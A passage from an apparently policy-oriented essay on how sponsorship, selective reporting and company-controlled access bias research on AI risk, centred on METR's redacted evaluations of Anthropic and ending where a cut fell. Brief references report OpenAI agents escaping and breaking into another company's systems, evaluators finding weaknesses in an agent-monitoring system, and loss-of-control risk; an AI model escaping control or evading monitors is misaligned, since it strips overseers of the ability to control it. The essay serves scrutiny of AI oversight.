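*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) gives the general formulas, which include a term for bias within studies, such as changing the definition of success after seeing the data. If such bias turns a tenth of the results that should have been negative into positive ones, the first official's 80% should be 59%, even if the company published everything. Ioannidis expected the problem to be worse in fields where methods are unsettled and researchers report only their best results, and gave AI methods as an example.

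The arithmetic is the same for a sponsor who wants to find danger. Suppose a donor is convinced that a new model deceives its operators, and pays for 20 tests. If the model doesn't deceive them and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. An official who sees only that result, and who previously thought deception was 20% likely, will now think it 80% likely. The donor needn't stand to gain financially. Ioannidis points out that scientists can be prejudiced simply because they believe in a theory or are committed to their earlier findings.

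Hiding a real danger is even easier. With 80% power, each study misses the danger 20% of the time, so five studies have a 67% chance of producing at least one reassuring result, and 20 studies have a 99% chance. An official who thought the danger 20% likely and takes one reassuring study at face value will lower that estimate to 5%. If the official knows that the sponsor picked the study from 20, the estimate should stay at about 20%, because the study provides almost no evidence.

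Repeating the study helps a lot, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) show in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. If an independent team repeated the safeguard study once and committed to publishing whatever it found, the better-informed official's estimate would rise from 28% to 86% after a success and fall to 8% after a failure. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

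### Passing on only the favourable results

A sponsor can also selectively publicise other people's findings without interfering in the research. The tobacco industry did this for decades. In December 1953, after scientists had shown that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed to use science to counter such findings. The committee they set up sent a pamphlet of favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers in 1954. Internal documents later revealed that the industry had known about the dangers of smoking, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts. A 1998 legal settlement required the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies to be dissolved.

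*Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) describes a later case, in which a study compared lung cancer rates in non-smokers with and without a smoking spouse. The study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, so its result was compatible with anything from half the normal risk to more than double. The Times reported it under a headline saying that there was no significant danger. Within three days, a body funded by the tobacco industry was using the article.

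Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to test how well this strategy can work. The scientists in the model know that treatment A succeeds half the time, but not whether treatment B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better, succeeding, say, 55% of the time. Each scientist starts with a random belief about B. In every round, they try the treatment they favour a fixed number of times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

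The policymakers in the model run no tests. They start out giving B less than a 50% chance of being better, then listen to some of the scientists and update by the same rule. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without altering any, forwards to the policymakers only those in which B did badly.

Under many settings the scientists become almost certain that B is better while the policymakers become almost certain that it isn't. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war and write the average change in a policymaker's belief in B as

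new belief = Y_P × Y_S × old belief

where Y_S, the scientists' effect, is always above 1 and Y_P, the propagandist's effect, is always below 1. Whether the policymaker moves towards the truth depends on whether the two multiply to more than 1.

A rough calculation shows how the propagandist can outweigh what a policymaker hears from scientists. Suppose B's true success rate is 55% and 20 scientists each test it ten times in a round. On average, about five of the 20 studies will show more failures than successes, with about 16 more failures than successes in total. Studies heard directly from scientists average one more success than failures, so the policymaker has to listen to about 16 of the 20 scientists to cancel out the propagandist. If each scientist tested B 100 times instead of ten, listening to two would be enough.

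Small studies are therefore very useful to a propagandist. Having more scientists can also help the propagandist if policymakers still listen to the same few, because there are more misleading results to choose from. In another version of the model, the propagandist runs experiments honestly but publishes only the favourable ones. The propagandist then does best by splitting the work into the smallest studies possible. A propagandist able to run 1,000 tests could make each one a separate study and publish only the failures, so that B would seem never to work.

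Well-meaning people can have a similar effect. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything.

The model's policymakers are more gullible than most real ones. They trust the propagandist's results as much as anyone else's, and they count a result twice if they also hear it from a scientist. The propagandist had less influence when Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting. Real officials know who lobbyists work for and discount what lobbyists tell them, but they may not do this when the selected results reach them through a newspaper or a respected scientist. Small samples are also common in AI testing, including the UK institute's test of Mythos Preview, because long tests are expensive.

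### Funding researchers whose methods already suit the sponsor

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show how a field can become biased even if nobody hides a result or changes their mind for money. Their example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so many cardiologists thought these drugs would save lives. In the late 1970s they disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle used a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for the one that matters. They measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks.

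Drug companies paid for the quicker studies. Morganroth held the same views on method before and after working with them. When Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. The researchers they continued to fund published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The surrogate slowly became the default, even for researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had already killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

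In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 researchers choose between the drug and no treatment. The drug is worse, succeeding 45% of the time compared with 50% for no treatment. But researchers measure success in different ways, so the model draws each one's success rates at random from normal distributions centred on those true rates. Some researchers therefore have methods that make the drug look better than no treatment. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

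Researchers occasionally leave, and newcomers copy the method of someone already in the field. A researcher's chance of being copied equals their share of all the trials. The company funds anyone whose method inflates the drug's success rate by more than a set amount (three percentage points in the main simulations). Funded researchers can run 20 or 100 extra trials per round, which gives them more influence on their colleagues' beliefs and makes newcomers more likely to copy their methods.

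The more researchers' methods differ, the less often the field settles on the right answer, even without company money. Company money makes the problem worse, and the effect grows with the amount. It has no such effect if all the researchers use the same method, because the company has nobody to favour.

In the model, public funding can worsen the problem it is meant to remedy, because an agency that funds the most productive researchers gives extra money to those the company has already made productive. Results improve only when the agency ignores company-funded work in judging applicants.

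The company in this model knows in advance how each scientist's method will turn out, and Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that no real company could. They built a version in which the company starts out ignorant and learns from each round of results whom to fund. The company still pulled the field away from the truth. They also doubt that a public agency could tell which work to ignore, since researchers often fail to disclose company money. In their simulations, a funder that chose whom to fund at random counteracted the bias.

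Neither model measures how often this happens, but both show that an honest researcher who says "nobody told me what to find" may be right even though the field is biased. The funder doesn't have to be seeking profit. A foundation that expects catastrophe might prefer researchers whose test scenarios tend to bring out alarming behaviour, and an AI company might prefer those whose scenarios seldom do. In both cases, students would learn the favoured method from the people with the most money and papers.

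### Why technology research is more exposed

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology research is more exposed to industry influence because the companies that governments might regulate also produce and control the data. Scientists outside the tobacco industry, by contrast, could buy cigarettes and test the tar on mice. Most of the paper's examples come from social media.

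Studies of a product's benefits can use a looser standard for what counts as a finding than studies of its harms. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by luck. Later studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter standard that corrects for testing many things at once. One of them found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%. This result had a 1.5% chance of arising by luck before the correction, but it didn't count as significant afterwards. The stricter standard is good practice, and the studies were years apart, so the difference may not have been deliberate. But anyone who compares the two sets of findings will get too favorable a view of Facebook.

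Meta also made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content during the election research. The academics and the journals' reviewers didn't know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting factories with air filters only while someone measures the pollution. The academics had published their plans in advance, but that couldn't protect them from changes only Meta knew about.

In an earlier project, Meta gave academics a dataset that was missing nearly half of the users whose political leanings the company had identified. Researchers discovered this only after several papers had come out. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check the dataset against. Companies can also study a question privately before deciding whether to invite academics to study it again, so even when a collaboration promises to publish any result, the company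 may already know what its own study found.

Outsiders who collect their own data run other risks. Facebook threatened legal action against a New York University project that gathered data on Facebook adverts without permission, and X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. The companies are also far richer. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2024, while US federal grants for studying misinformation totalled $267 million over four years.

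Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose examples to support their argument, so their paper can't show how common such problems are. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to count industry ties. They took 295 papers on social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%. A fairly small group of authors, 21%, had any of these ties.

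Company ties were especially common in papers about users sharing misinformation and rare in papers about how the platforms work. That fits the idea that companies prefer research that puts responsibility on users. But the study doesn't show whether companies changed what these scientists worked on or chose scientists who already worked on it. It also didn't test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies than other papers on the same questions.

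### What researchers have measured for AI

The evidence is thinner for AI research. Gnewuch measured how often people cite industry-funded papers and what those papers cite, but not whether their findings favour the funder. Casper and colleagues report that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article on how to regulate AI, did not disclose that five of its 17 authors were affiliated with for-profit companies. One of the five was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were.

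No study of AI risk research seems to have compared the results of sponsored and independent work on the same question, as Lundh's did in medicine. So nobody knows how large the funding effect in AI is, or even whether it tends to make risks look smaller. AI researchers are probably not immune to something that affects medical researchers, but using the medical ratio of 1.27 as an estimate for AI would be a guess.

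Such a study would be hard to do. Lundh and colleagues could draw on many trials in which the sponsor obviously wanted its product to work and be safe. With AI, whoever sorted the studies would have to decide whether a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking hurts the company that made it or helps advertise the model. Researchers also seldom repeat each other's AI tests in the same form, and a newer model may replace the tested one within months.

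The worked example applies well to claims about averages, such as how much a safeguard reduces successful attacks, but poorly to claims about whether a model can do something at all. If a model breaks into a network once in 20 attempts, and the researchers have checked that it got in, it has shown that it can do so. Publishing only that attempt would exaggerate how reliable the model is, but the finding that it has the ability would still be correct. Selective reporting is more misleading when a company says its testers found no dangerous ability, because outsiders then need to know how hard the testers tried and whether other testers found something.

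AI researchers can repeat many of their tests much more easily than medical researchers can. A new drug trial can take years, while Anthropic reran Amazon's exploit task on other models during the June dispute. Outsiders can do the same with any model they can use, as long as the original researchers publish their method. This doesn't help with unreleased models or with harms that show up only in users' conversations.

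Outcomes are harder to measure in AI risk research than in cardiology. Cardiologists learned that their surrogate was misleading because someone eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. Nobody can run such a trial for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so research on the worst AI risks has to rely on surrogates such as simulated networks and staged tests of deception. A sponsor on either side can favour the surrogate that produces the result it wants, and it may be a long time before anyone discovers that the surrogate was wrong.

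## Outside evaluators who depend on companies for access

Anyone can rerun a published test on a model that is publicly sold, but outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model or find out how the company uses it internally. METR, the Californian non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, has received such permission from several companies. In the autumn of 2026, it spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them.

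An evaluator needs access to the model, preferably with its reasoning visible (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). To answer many questions, evaluators also need the company's internal data, such as how much computing power went into training or how much of their work employees hand over to AI. They also interview staff to learn what the data mean.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release to see how good the model was at AI research. Anthropic supplied information about this and other models, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also answered a questionnaire, made one employee available for an interview and gave METR access to the model for ten business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic had provided and what it already knew about earlier models. This arrangement depends on the company being honest.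 In October 2025, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not hold up against a company trying to game the review.

Companies decide whether to grant this access. Bills in the US Congress would require them to admit evaluators, but none has become law, and the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

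### What a company can do to an evaluator

A company can refuse an evaluator access, grant it too late to matter, cut parts of the evaluator's report, or not invite the evaluator back.

Outsiders would find it hardest to spot the last of these. METR charges nothing for its assessments, so it has no fee to lose, but much of its work needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026. The money is for work that includes tracking how far AI improves itself, assessing risks, testing companies' monitoring systems and investigating incidents. METR's staff know they could do far less of this work if the companies stopped giving them access.

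Cuts are easier to study, because METR usually states what rights a company had over the text. The terms have varied a lot within one year:

| Published in 2026 | Subject of METR's work | Company's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | AI agents used inside four companies | Approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Review and edit the summary | METR signed off on the final text |
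| 20 October | Anthropic's case that its models would not act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings | Veto publication, redact any part | No redactions, minor changes to wording and method |
| 5 November | Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A company's formal rights do not reliably predict what it will cut. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the harshest terms in the table, yet Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Their review was fairly light and drew only on a report that Anthropic had written. The November assessment used raw data about how Anthropic trains its models, which would be valuable to competitors. An evaluator who learns more of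 what a company wants to keep secret will probably publish a smaller share of it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, dated May, came out of a trial exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. METR says the companies had no editorial control. But a company could withdraw from the exercise silently, and the public report omits some unflattering claims.

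METR may have needed such terms to get four competitors to take part at all, but a right to leave silently creates the same problem as unpublished studies. If a company could see its results and then withdraw without anyone mentioning it, the public would only hear about the companies that were content to stay. Readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out.

Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by describing what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked whether the redactions affected the findings. Lucas Sato, of METR, replied that they did not, and listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. In March 2026, METR reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude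 Opus 4.6, including the text hidden from readers and the labels Anthropic had put on the redactions (METR 2026).

This works well when the redacted material is minor. In November it was most of the best evidence.

### METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI doing the research. AI that speeds up its own development could leave people less and less time to find and fix problems, so officials have reason to care about the answer.

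METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. METR used them mostly to analyse data.

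METR published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR called it highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old pace, the past 12 months of improvement in Anthropic's models would have taken about 23 months (interval 18 to 34).

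That interval accounts for noise in the scores, but not for METR's choices about how to analyse them. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested this number might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

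METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was uncertain too. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from released models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, covered the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

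Even well-informed people had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and Mowshowitz says that METR's own team did not expect a substantial one either. That counts in METR's favour, because evaluators who set out to confirm what they already believe seldom get results that surprise them.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining its redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR could share its most general conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not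 discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, because METR had looked at data on several stages of training and the computing power each used, which could show a rival what works. If the worry is that AI is advancing too quickly, helping other companies catch up would also make things worse. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and nobody who hasn't seen the material can tell how much of it had to be removed for safety.

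The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, that might stop progress from accelerating further. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw none that would. This may be the assessment's most important finding for an official deciding how urgently to act, but outsiders cannot check it.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure what to make of it. This makes the redactions more serious than if they hid a simple count, because readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. Another competent team might have read the same data differently.

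As with Amazon's report on Fable, the company's interests are weak evidence of whether the finding is right. Anthropic's shares were about to go on sale, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, though regulators might not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and the finding supported that call.

### The public and private versions of one report

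Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and how it manages the danger. The private version of its August 2026 report, which it showed to METR, differed from the public version on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the wording of the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private numbers to calculate the research speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

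The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but it left out that the estimate was uncertain and close to the threshold of a twofold speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) then repeated the statement without that context, telling readers that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast. In September, Anthropic gave a lower bound instead, saying in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5-fold. An official who saw both statements could have worked out that the company's estimate was between 1.5 and 2, but not that it was almost 2.

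This figure and METR's own estimate of about two measure slightly different things. Anthropic was estimating how much faster its research goes with AI than it would without. METR was estimating how much faster the models improve now than they did in an earlier period, for whatever reason. Suppose that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's contribution the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by

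2 / 1.2 = 1.67

Given these numbers, progress could be twice as fast as before even if AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. This calculation is rough because AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period, which would make its total effect larger. Still, METR's headline estimate doesn't prove the public sentence wrong. The 1.97 figure and the admission in the private report are better grounds for calling that sentence misleading.

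A small difference like this can matter because companies tie safety measures to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

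METR published that review almost three months after the public report came out, and by then Anthropic had newer models. Legislators can still use a correction that late, but it doesn't help an official who has only a few days to decide about a single model.

### METR's critical review of May 2026

METR had already criticised one of these reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In a review published on 8 May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

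Much of the problem was a survey in which Anthropic asked its own staff how they used the model. METR thought the results provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could affect the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no".

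METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research long before that, which METR thought could also be dangerous. METR went on to study this possibility at Anthropic in the autumn.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had come out since, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public reports of the model automating a whole field. METR published a second version of the review to cover changes that Anthropic was expected to make to its report, but advised readers to rely on the first, which dealt with the report as METR had received it. Publishing both was sensible, because readers of the second version alone might never have learned what was wrong with the original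 report.

Anthropic's report drew heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that the public could not see. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The May review is good evidence that METR will publicly criticise a company on which it depends. Anthropic did not punish METR for it, and three months later gave it much deeper access. But the review was a fairly easy test for both sides, because METR faulted the argument and accepted the conclusion. It did the same in November, when it agreed that the risk was low. METR may simply have been right both times. A harder test would be telling a company, shortly before a planned launch, that a model was too dangerous to release. METR has not done that so far in its reviews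 of Anthropic's risk reports.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September and October 2026 Anthropic began bringing evaluators into the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. They can check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and can report incidents.

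An ordinary reviewer mostly sees what the company chooses to share. A reviewer embedded in the company can also notice things nobody thought to mention, or ask an engineer why a chart stops in June. This may be the greatest advantage of embedding, since many of the problems in the previous section came from data that academics did not know were missing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic and that the company could not veto what they published. This was a real concession, since the review METR published five days later was still subject to a veto under older terms. Anthropic still kept the right to redact. The announcement said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, but when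 METR published its conclusions about acceleration three weeks later, most of the best evidence was missing.

Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, owning no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR passes the financial part of this test. Whether it passes the operational part depends on how one treats its need for access. METR could survive without Anthropic, but it could not do this sort of work at Anthropic without the company's consent. The same is true of any outside evaluator, so a strict reading of the criterion would exclude them all until a law or a regulator guarantees access.

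Financial independence is harder for Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic is paying it for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a general interest in customers thinking the technology is safe. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in the same announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that pooled or government funding would be better. No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

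Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and is talking to Hugging Face. Using several evaluators should help, provided some of them examine the same question. If METR studies acceleration, SecureBio studies biology and Accenture tests safeguards, each finding still depends on one team's judgment.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In October METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several. OpenAI added embedded assessments in November. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March and also found new weaknesses. Results like these are embarrassing for the company, but it can fix the faults, so it benefits from letting the evaluators in. A company gains less by admitting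 someone who might conclude that it should stop training a model.

### The dispute over METR's independence

METR's critics don't accept that refusing fees makes it independent. SE Gyges argued against its independence in a September 2026 essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Bak-Coleman made a related case in November, attacking the ties between AI investors, charities and evaluators.

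This criticism can be right even if nobody at METR has ever softened a sentence for money. People who share friends, former employers and a general view of AI tend to find the same arguments persuasive and the same questions worth asking. They may accept a colleague's uncertain estimate when an outsider would ask for the data. AI safety is a small field with many such connections, and working in a company's office will create more.

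Free tokens also tie evaluators to AI companies. Chan and Huamani reported that over the years companies have given METR tokens that it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR doesn't count free tokens as payment, but it would otherwise have to buy the ones it uses for its own work. In the autumn assessment, it used them mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, which seems harmless. Transluce's policy, written to comply with a new standard for evaluators called AEF-1, requires it to publicly disclose computing credits and say whether a company paid for an evaluation. When the policy was last updated, Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

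METR's best defence is its record. It said publicly that one Anthropic report failed to support its own conclusion and that another used a less informative description than the figures allowed. It discloses who could edit its texts, and readers know about the November redactions because METR had negotiated the right to mention them. But the record also includes a summary that Anthropic could edit, the companies' option to leave silently, and unflattering claims that were never published. These facts show that METR depends on the companies, which it has mostly been open about, but not that this dependence led it to a false conclusion.

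Axios has reported that evaluators also face political suspicion over their ties to effective altruism, whose members have long been prominent among those warning about catastrophic AI risks. People with that suspicion are more likely to expect evaluators to exaggerate a danger than to excuse a company. The same evaluator could make both errors, overrating the danger of AI in general while being too kind to the company it thinks is handling that danger best. The November assessment could be read as an alarm from people inclined to raise one, or as a report that did not reveal Anthropic's secrets.

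People also doubt evaluators' methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators while questions remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. The two problems make each other worse, because without agreement on how to measure a risk, an evaluator's bias can affect the results more and is harder for others to catch.

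### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) addresses this problem for loss of control, the danger that powerful AI systems escape human control or take control themselves. Cotra published the essay in a personal capacity, six weeks before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra thinks it is premature to have evaluators verify companies' safety claims about this danger, although many people want such verification. In Cotra's view, the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

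There are also no settled ways to measure the danger. Companies publish scores on tests of how well a model keeps to what people want, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to do well on the tests. So Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence in whatever ways they can think of, and publishing as much of it as possible. METR's May review was mostly a check on Anthropic's argument, while the autumn assessment was closer to what Cotra has in mind.

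External scientists would still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they would not have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard questions, because "they should be able to read our reports and form their own views". Cotra expects this to help in several ways.

Companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so they mostly learn about one another's safety work from public papers and reports, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. For the industry to agree on standards, its engineers need to know what other companies do and whether it works.

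Scientists outside the industry could join discussions about standards, but at present they know too little to take part. Their incentives also differ from those of company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone but they would gain much less from faster progress. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a different balance between safety and speed.

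Finally, outsiders could check evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody outside can tell whether it did a good job, and a company can pick an evaluator it expects to be friendly. A weak investigation is harder to hide when the evaluator has to show its evidence and methods. Such disclosure would address the complaints about METR better than any rule on friendships or donations could. Readers can't measure how much a shared social circle affects an evaluator's judgment, but they don't need to if they can check the evidence themselves.

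Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, because they have limited time and must respect companies' secrets. METR's joint report on the Hugging Face break-in had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. Cotra nevertheless thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as the people who wrote it can.

Nobody could say that of the November assessment. The difference is probably due to the subject. An account of how some agents broke into another company's systems embarrasses OpenAI but doesn't help a competitor train a better model. Evidence about acceleration is largely evidence about training, so companies will be most reluctant to publish it. Evaluators can therefore expect to publish the least about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, which Cotra and others think is what the public most needs to know.

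Anthropic's position is somewhat persuasive, because a redacted assessment is clearly better than none. The public learned from this one that internal models were improving faster than released ones suggested. Mowshowitz likewise praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a necessary concession, while wishing there had been fewer. But companies and officials could come to treat redacted assessments as enough. A company could then admit evaluators, let them publish a general conclusion, and withhold the evidence indefinitely.

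Other experts can check a judgment even when the evidence for it is confidential. A second team with the same access as METR could study the data and write its conclusions before seeing METR's. Anthropic could also publish the redacted parts after a delay, since information about training loses its commercial value as models age. Neither would satisfy Cotra's wish to involve the whole scientific community, but the second team would at least show whether other experts share METR's interpretation.

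Mowshowitz also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full assessment. The company would no longer decide who sees the evidence, and its competitors would gain nothing as long as Congress kept the material confidential. Legislators would have to interpret data that METR and Anthropic's own researchers found ambiguous, and they would need technical advisers who do not depend on Anthropic for access.

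## Scientific panels that sum up the evidence for governments

Legislators can't read most of the research on AI. The AI conference NeurIPS alone received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, as Bommasani notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). An official who reads only a few studies may get the ones a sponsor picked, as the policymakers do in Weatherall and colleagues' model. One remedy is to ask a panel of scientists to read everything on a question and report where the balance of evidence lies, though even a good panel can't take account of unpublished studies.

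Governments first decide what a panel should cover and whether it may recommend policies. Someone then chooses the members, who gather the studies and write drafts. Outside experts usually comment on the drafts. The members have to decide what to write where they disagree, and in some panels governments approve the final text.

In 2003 David Cash and colleagues, who studied how science gets into environmental policy, proposed three tests of useful advice. Advice is credible if the evidence and reasoning are sound. It is relevant if it answers a question officials face in time for them to act on it. It is legitimate if the people affected think the process was fair and their views were taken seriously.

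A panel that does better on one test often does worse on another. An extra round of review makes a report more credible, but the report may then arrive after the decision. Company engineers know things about AI models that nobody else does, but their presence on a panel may make the public doubt that it is fair. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, is most concerned with a third conflict, between scientists and governments. He argues that scientists lose credibility if governments are too involved, but that governments ignore the findings if they are shut out.

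### The climate panel

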